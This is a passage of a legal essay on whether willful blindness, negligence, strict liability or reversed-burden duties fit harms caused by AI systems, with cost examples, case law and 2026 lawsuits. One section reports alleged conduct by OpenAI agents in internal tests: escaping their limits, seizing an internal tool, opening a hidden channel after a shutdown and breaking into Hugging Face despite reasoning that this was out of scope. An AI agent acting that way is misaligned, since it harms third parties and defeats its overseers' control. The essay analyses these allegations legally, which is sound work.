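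Perrier's score, which rises as a search becomes cheaper and more reliable, builds on the same idea. Its error rate combines three ways in which a search can fail: it may miss the right document, an AI model may misstate what the document says, or a checker may approve a wrong answer. If these errors are independent,

total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error)(1 − generation error)(1 − verification error)

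Suppose the product manager could have asked an internal AI search tool whether anyone had raised safety concerns. With error rates of 10, 5 and 5 percent, the total error is about 19 percent. If the search costs a tenth of the reference amount, the score is about 0.74. A court that set its threshold at 0.7 would find that the company could easily have known of the suspicion.

Perrier treats a score like this as support for constructive knowledge, meaning the company ought to have known. Willful blindness also requires that someone deliberately chose not to run the search, or arranged the company's systems to avoid it. The formula measures neither that choice nor anyone's belief, so a plaintiff would still have to prove both with e-mails and testimony.

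Perrier also does not say where courts should set the measure's thresholds, and demonstrates it only in a toy simulation with two invented companies, 62 documents and four questions. A company that buys better search tools raises its own score, so the measure could discourage companies from buying the tools that would keep them informed. Perrier answers that a company with persistently poor systems is negligent, but this again makes the case about care rather than belief.

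### General suspicion and specific facts

Even when an employee suspects something, the suspicion may be too general. Courts often distinguish knowing that a kind of harm occurs from knowing about the particular harm at issue. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit considered a law that shields websites from liability for infringing uploads they do not know about. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that these estimates alone did not show knowledge of particular infringing clips, though internal messages about such clips might. It added that willful blindness could establish knowledge, but only of specific instances of infringement.

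Any maker of a health chatbot knows that it will sometimes give bad advice, and any maker of a large model knows that users will try to defeat its safeguards. If such general knowledge were enough, every developer would meet the belief requirement for every resulting harm. Almost none would meet it if a plaintiff had to show that staff foresaw one particular patient's injury. For the chatbot, the right level of specificity is probably somewhere between, such as a belief that the product gives dangerous painkiller doses to people with kidney disease. How specific the fact must be depends on the statute, and few statutes were written with such products in mind.

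Patent law has dealt with companies that avoid a whole category of facts. Some technology companies forbid employees to read other companies' patents, because knowing about a patent can increase the damages for infringing it. The lawyers Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri described such companies' reasoning as "ignorance is bliss", according to Stanford Law School.

Courts disagreed in 2019 about whether a policy against reviewing patents amounts to willful blindness. In *Motiva Patents, LLC v. Sony Corporation*, a federal court in eastern Texas refused to dismiss a claim against Sony's co-defendant HTC. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages*, the judge treated creating and enforcing such a policy as the kind of deliberate action the doctrine requires. But in another case, the same court dismissed a claim for enhanced damages against Motorola, even assuming that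 Motorola had a similar policy.

In *VLSI v. Intel*, a court held that Intel's ban on reading outsiders' patents was "insufficient to meet the test of willful blindness" (JMBM, 2019). The court allowed VLSI to try again if it found more evidence. That ruling and the one in *Motiva* both addressed only the complaint. According to RPX, Motiva dropped its case soon after its ruling and filed a new one.

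The Intel ruling seems closer to the Global-Tech test. A blanket policy is good evidence of avoidance, but it covers both patents the company infringes and patents it does not, so it does not show that the company believed it was infringing any particular one. An AI developer that never reviews user conversations for medical harm would be in a similar position until some employee came to believe a particular harm was very probable. If the company then kept the policy to avoid finding out, the case against it would be much stronger.

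Copyright plaintiffs have made similar arguments against AI companies. Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic over song lyrics, claiming among other things that it contributed to infringement by Claude's users. A federal judge in California dismissed that claim in March 2025 but allowed an amended version to proceed in October. The publishers argued that Anthropic must have known users were asking for lyrics, because it built safeguards against reproducing them. In November 2025 a judge in New York let Advance Local Media and other publishers pursue a similar claim against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The October and November rulings decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue.

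The Supreme Court then made knowledge much less important in this area. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies sued an internet provider that kept serving subscribers it knew to be infringing copyright. The Court held that knowledge alone does not make a provider liable for contributing to infringement. The provider must intend its service to be used to infringe, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

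Willful blindness only substitutes for knowledge, so proving it no longer establishes this kind of liability. Publishers can still claim that a developer infringes directly when its own model copies their work, but that claim does not depend on knowledge. *Cox* leaves the willful blindness doctrine intact where a statute makes knowledge sufficient, as many criminal statutes do.

### What a company's own records can prove

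Companies can still be held liable despite these difficulties. The defendant in *Global-Tech* was a company, and the justices inferred its belief from the experience and conduct of its chief executive. *Bank of New England* also depended largely on what particular people knew and said. A plaintiff needs evidence about someone in the right position, and AI developers produce a lot of it. Their staff write risk assessments before a release, publish safety reports and discuss odd behavior in internal messages. The search tools that Perrier describes would also help a plaintiff's lawyers find the researcher's notes after the harm.

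Internal records prove belief more easily than deliberate avoidance. A safety report that names a suspected danger shows what its writers thought, but it also shows that the company was investigating. The most damaging record would connect the suspicion to a decision not to check, such as a message from a manager who has read the report and cancels the follow-up test because of what it might reveal.

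A lawsuit filed in September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in relies heavily on records of this kind. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes OpenAI's own account of the test. The plaintiff, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the unauthorized access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The company's state of mind matters because California's anti-hacking statute applies to people who act "knowingly". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

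Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the alleged sequence. The agents had reached the internet by May 26 and took control of an internal software tool on June 26. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents quickly set up a new hidden channel and broke into Hugging Face on July 10 and 11. LASST also alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking.

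If these allegations are true, the shutdown on July 5 is further evidence that staff knew the agents had escaped their limits, but weaker evidence that anyone expected another escape. An employee who repairs a security hole and restarts a test may believe that the repair worked. LASST would need to show that someone involved in the restart thought another escape was highly probable and avoided finding out. Running the tests without filters fits recklessness better than willful blindness, because it made harm more likely but did not keep anyone ignorant.

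LASST also alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems, and cites records in which some of them reasoned that their conduct was out of scope and unethical. If a court attributed the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, as Diamantis's proposal might allow, it would not have to find an employee who held the required belief. The usual rule, however, attributes employees' knowledge to a company, and an AI agent is not an employee. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from arguing in defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but removing that defense does not prove that the company acted knowingly.

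California filed its own suit in November. The state's attorney general called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", and OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI is right, the whole industry seems to know in general that agents misbehave. A company with a long record of similar incidents has more specific knowledge, and each incident its staff investigate makes it harder for them to say they did not expect the next.

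## Whether negligence, recklessness or strict liability fits AI harms better

People injured by an AI system usually want compensation, and under negligence or strict liability they can claim it without proving what anyone at the company believed. Critics of the willful blindness analogy say these standards also give developers a better reason to look for problems. Whether they do depends on how likely a defect is and how good the available tests are.

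### When a test is worth running

Suppose a developer is about to release a health chatbot that has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous defect. A defective chatbot would cause $50 million of harm. A test that always finds the defect costs $1 million, and the fix costs another $3 million. If the developer releases the chatbot untested, the expected harm is

0.10 × $50m = $5m

If it tests first, it spends on average

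$1m + 0.10 × $3m = $1.3m

A strictly liable developer pays for whatever harm it causes, so it would spend $1.3 million on the test to avoid $5 million of expected harm to patients. Negligence has the same effect if courts apply it well. A court would find it careless to skip the test, so the developer would again owe $5 million on average.

Under a knowledge-based standard, the developer does better by not testing. If it doesn't test, it expects to pay nothing, because it does not know of any defect and a 10 percent chance of one is not the high probability that willful blindness requires. If it tests and finds the defect, it must pay for the fix or release the chatbot knowing of the danger.

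Willful blindness applies only once the suspicion is much stronger, and by then the test may no longer be worth running. At a 90 percent chance of a defect, testing first costs $3.7 million on average, so a developer that can make the $3 million fix without the test results should do so. Tests are most useful when the developer is unsure, which is when the belief requirement is hardest to meet.

Recklessness covers more cases because awareness of a substantial risk is enough. A manager who knows about the 10 percent chance and refuses to spend $1 million is probably reckless. But a plaintiff must still identify someone in the company who was aware of the risk.

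Real tests of opaque systems miss some defects. If the test finds only 20 percent of them, testing and fixing cost $1.06 million on average, and the missed defects leave $4 million of expected harm. The total of $5.06 million is slightly more than the $5 million of expected harm without testing, so none of these standards gives the developer a reason to run the test. The developer pays for the $5 million of harm under strict liability, while under negligence the victims bear it unless releasing the chatbot was itself careless.

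With these costs, a test becomes worth running once it finds about 21 percent of defects. Negligence can still fail to make developers run tests that are only somewhat better than that, because a plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. A test that finds 40 percent of defects brings the total down to $4.12 million, so a reasonable developer would run it. But it would probably have missed the defect that injured any particular patient. If courts require proof that the test would more likely than not have prevented the injury, the patient loses, and a developer that expects this will skip the test.

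| | Test finds every defect | Test finds 40 percent | Test finds 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected cost with testing (without it: $5m) | $1.3m | $4.12m | $5.06m |
| Knowledge or willful blindness | Developer skips the test | Developer skips the test | Developer skips the test |
| Negligence | Developer tests | Developer skips the test, unless courts relax the proof of causation | Developer skips the test, and victims bear the harm unless the release was careless |
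| Strict liability | Developer tests | Developer tests | Developer skips the test and pays for the harm |

### Adapting negligence to opaque systems

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the fullest defense of negligence. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. It also covers harms that product liability misses because nobody sold anything, such as those caused by an AI agent that escapes during internal testing. Courts can apply negligence without understanding a neural network. They judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and could judge AI developers the same way.

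Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the usual proof of causation when requiring it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. If courts took this approach to AI, which not all would, the developer in the example would have a reason to run the 40 percent test.

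Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove, by adapting a doctrine from product liability. In many states, a product's obvious malfunction is enough evidence of a defect for the case to reach a jury. Under the proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could reach the jury with no other evidence that the developer was careless. A malfunction might be behavior that would be a crime if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it took reasonable care.

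Applying the malfunction doctrine to AI would help plaintiffs who cannot find an independent expert, since many specialists used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. Developers would also gain nothing by having no test results on file. But the doctrine covers only clear failures, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide. It may not cover a chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

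A larger gap is that negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. If an AI agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, the company may spend heavily on an investigation and still have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty to take care not to release agents whose behavior would be a crime or intentional wrong if a human did it. Courts would have to create that duty, and they have long resisted liability for financial loss because such liability could be almost unlimited.

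Some negligence claims may fail earlier, if a judge decides that the developer owed the victim no duty. Abungu proposes a three-part reform for personal injuries caused by autonomous AI agents. States whose courts already presume a duty, such as Oregon, would keep their law. Elsewhere, judges would treat injuries from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable in general, with exceptions only in extraordinary cases, such as some involving national security. Juries would still examine the facts closely to decide whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote.

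Abungu illustrates the reform with an AI agent that schedules hospital operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list. The patient dies. In a state such as New York, where judges examine duty case by case, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this scheduling error, and might win before a jury heard the evidence. Under the reform, the lawsuit would go forward because the death belongs to a foreseeable category of harm.

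Critics of such reforms object that people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages of a negligence claim, and that a broader duty could encourage developers to build more transparent systems. The first answer is stronger, because the reform mainly changes who decides whether a harm was foreseeable. The reform covers only personal injury, so it would not help a company whose servers an AI agent broke into.

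Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the main advantage of negligence is its focus on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. Product liability and strict liability focus on the technology, which lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. Ignorance is also a poor excuse in a negligence case, because the law expects every developer to know the techniques a reasonable developer would know.

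Those techniques are hard to identify. Choi notes that software engineers have never agreed on what counts as reasonable practice, and suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. A developer that followed one accepted school of thought would avoid liability even if other experts disagreed with it. This could be too lenient in a young industry, because if no developer runs the $1 million test, skipping it is customary. Choi replies that experts would have to explain their customs in court, and that developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

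### Strict liability and the decision to release

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares building advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous and makes the people who engage in them pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Weil thinks negligence is too narrow for AI. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, not whether it should have released a system that nobody understands.

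In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil applies this argument to emergent behavior. If current science cannot predict or prevent a behavior, there is no precaution a court can blame the developer for omitting. The chatbot with the 20 percent test is such a case, and a negligence rule may leave its victims to bear the whole loss.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions, presumably because a jury would be unsympathetic to a claim that the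 behavior was unpredictable or unpreventable.

That is a good answer for egregious behavior. It is less certain for ordinary products because, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, courts sometimes refuse to let juries decide whether a company should have sold a product at all. If courts do this for AI, Weil's criticism of negligence is correct.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it deters useful work. Suppose the chatbot with the 20 percent test would earn the developer $4 million and bring another $4 million of benefits to people who do not pay for them. Releasing it is worthwhile overall, because $8 million of benefits exceeds $5 million of expected harm. But a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1 million, so it would not release the chatbot.

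Weil argues that liability slows innovation only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when developers should slow down. This argument holds for benefits that customers pay for, since the developer can raise its prices to cover the liability. Weil has suggested subsidies for the other benefits. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains its model to answer particular questions. If the developer must pay whenever someone misuses information about safe and unsafe doses of a medicine, it will train the model to refuse too often, however large the subsidy. That objection seems right, especially for general-purpose models, whose uses are too varied for a government to subsidize one by one.

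Both standards weaken when the possible harm exceeds what the developer can pay. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three levels of safety:

| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected liability, if strictly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m |
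| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m |

The last column follows from the example, since the developer can lose at most its $5 billion. Under strict liability, it would choose the basic measures. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced measures if it expected a court to accept them as reasonable care, because it would then pay only their $50 million cost. The figures do not support Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures. The developer would not spend $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million, even if the spending guaranteed that it would win in court.

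Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses, when a system has done limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, but concedes that this works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, the damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times as large as a developer could insure against. With only ten, they probably could not deter developers from taking the most extreme risks.

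Choi adds that strict liability encourages companies to use what they know about preventing harm, but merely penalizes them when they do not know how. In the example with the 20 percent test, the penalty still compensates victims and may lead the developer to delay the release, but it does not produce a better test unless the developer decides to invent one.

### Replacing mental states with duties

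Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to replace mental-state requirements with objective standards across the law of AI. Where a statute or doctrine requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, they would ask whether the people who designed and used an AI program acted reasonably. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by giving a human's job to a program that has no intentions.

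One argument is that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker had some awareness that the statements were threatening, because otherwise people might censor themselves. This reason does not apply to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear.

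This argument is convincing about the programs but less so about the people who would be liable for them, because fear of liability can lead developers to make their models less useful. Ayres and Balkin respond that the law does not excuse defamation just because listeners want to hear it. Their response does not address the accurate and useful information that a cautious developer would withhold. Their proposal would also need legislation wherever a statute says "knowingly" because, as Kennedy argued in *Global-Tech*, judges should not rewrite the mental state that Congress chose.

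*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a statute of this kind. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system, including for internal use. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The proposal is modeled on a 2023 British law that makes it a crime for a large organization to fail to prevent certain frauds committed for its benefit.

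Requiring a developer to prove that its precautions were reasonable puts the burden of proof on the party with the evidence. It also removes the need to find one employee who both suspected a danger and avoided confirming it. A developer that had skipped a cheap and reliable test would struggle to meet that burden, whatever its staff believed.

Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the message of a conviction. The same concern applies, less strongly, to Slabe's own proposal, which Slabe describes as essentially a negligence offense with the burden of proof reversed. Under that proposal, a careful company with poor records might be convicted, and a careless company would receive the same label as one that deliberately avoided the truth.

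Ramakrishnan suggests punishing avoidance more directly. Legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer harms someone and did not take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident, or did not hire independent experts to look for risks of that kind. These penalties would target the failure to investigate without requiring proof of what anyone suspected. Ramakrishnan doubts they would fully offset the incentives that liability creates, and concludes that governments must also require testing before harm occurs.

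### What plaintiffs and legislators choose

Recent lawsuits rely heavily on allegations of carelessness. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. The alleged shortening resembles a canceled test in a willful blindness case, but the family can use it to show a lack of care without proving why OpenAI hurried. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

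California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. That argument concerns what OpenAI should have anticipated, while LASST's suit over the same incident relies on a statute that requires knowledge.

Four nonprofits also sued five AI companies that month, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* calls the systems "black boxes" and says the companies know they have no reliable way to control them. The plaintiffs treat opacity as a reason to stop, although a defendant might offer it as an excuse. The knowledge they allege is general and would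 not satisfy a court that required belief in a specific fact. But they are seeking an order about future conduct under a law that does not generally require proof of intent.

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability in its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and AI systems. The directive was adopted in 2024 and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company must then rebut it.

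The directive allows a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered when the company released the product, though member states can limit it. The defense depends on the general state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for harms such as injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but a company like Hugging Face could not claim for a break-in.

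### Why knowledge still matters

None of these alternatives distinguishes well between degrees of blame. Suppose one developer skips the $1 million test because it thinks the risk is small, and another cancels the test because a manager is nearly certain of what it would reveal. If each chatbot causes $50 million of harm, both developers owe the same compensation under negligence or strict liability. Most people would say the second deserves a heavier punishment, and a court can impose one only by considering what the manager believed. Courts can do this under criminal statutes that require knowledge, or by awarding punitive damages for conscious disregard of a known danger.

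These heavier penalties for knowing harm restore some of the incentive to stay ignorant. Ramakrishnan notes that even under strict liability, a developer's own test results could expose it to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the risk. The willful blindness doctrine removes this incentive when developers already strongly suspect the truth.
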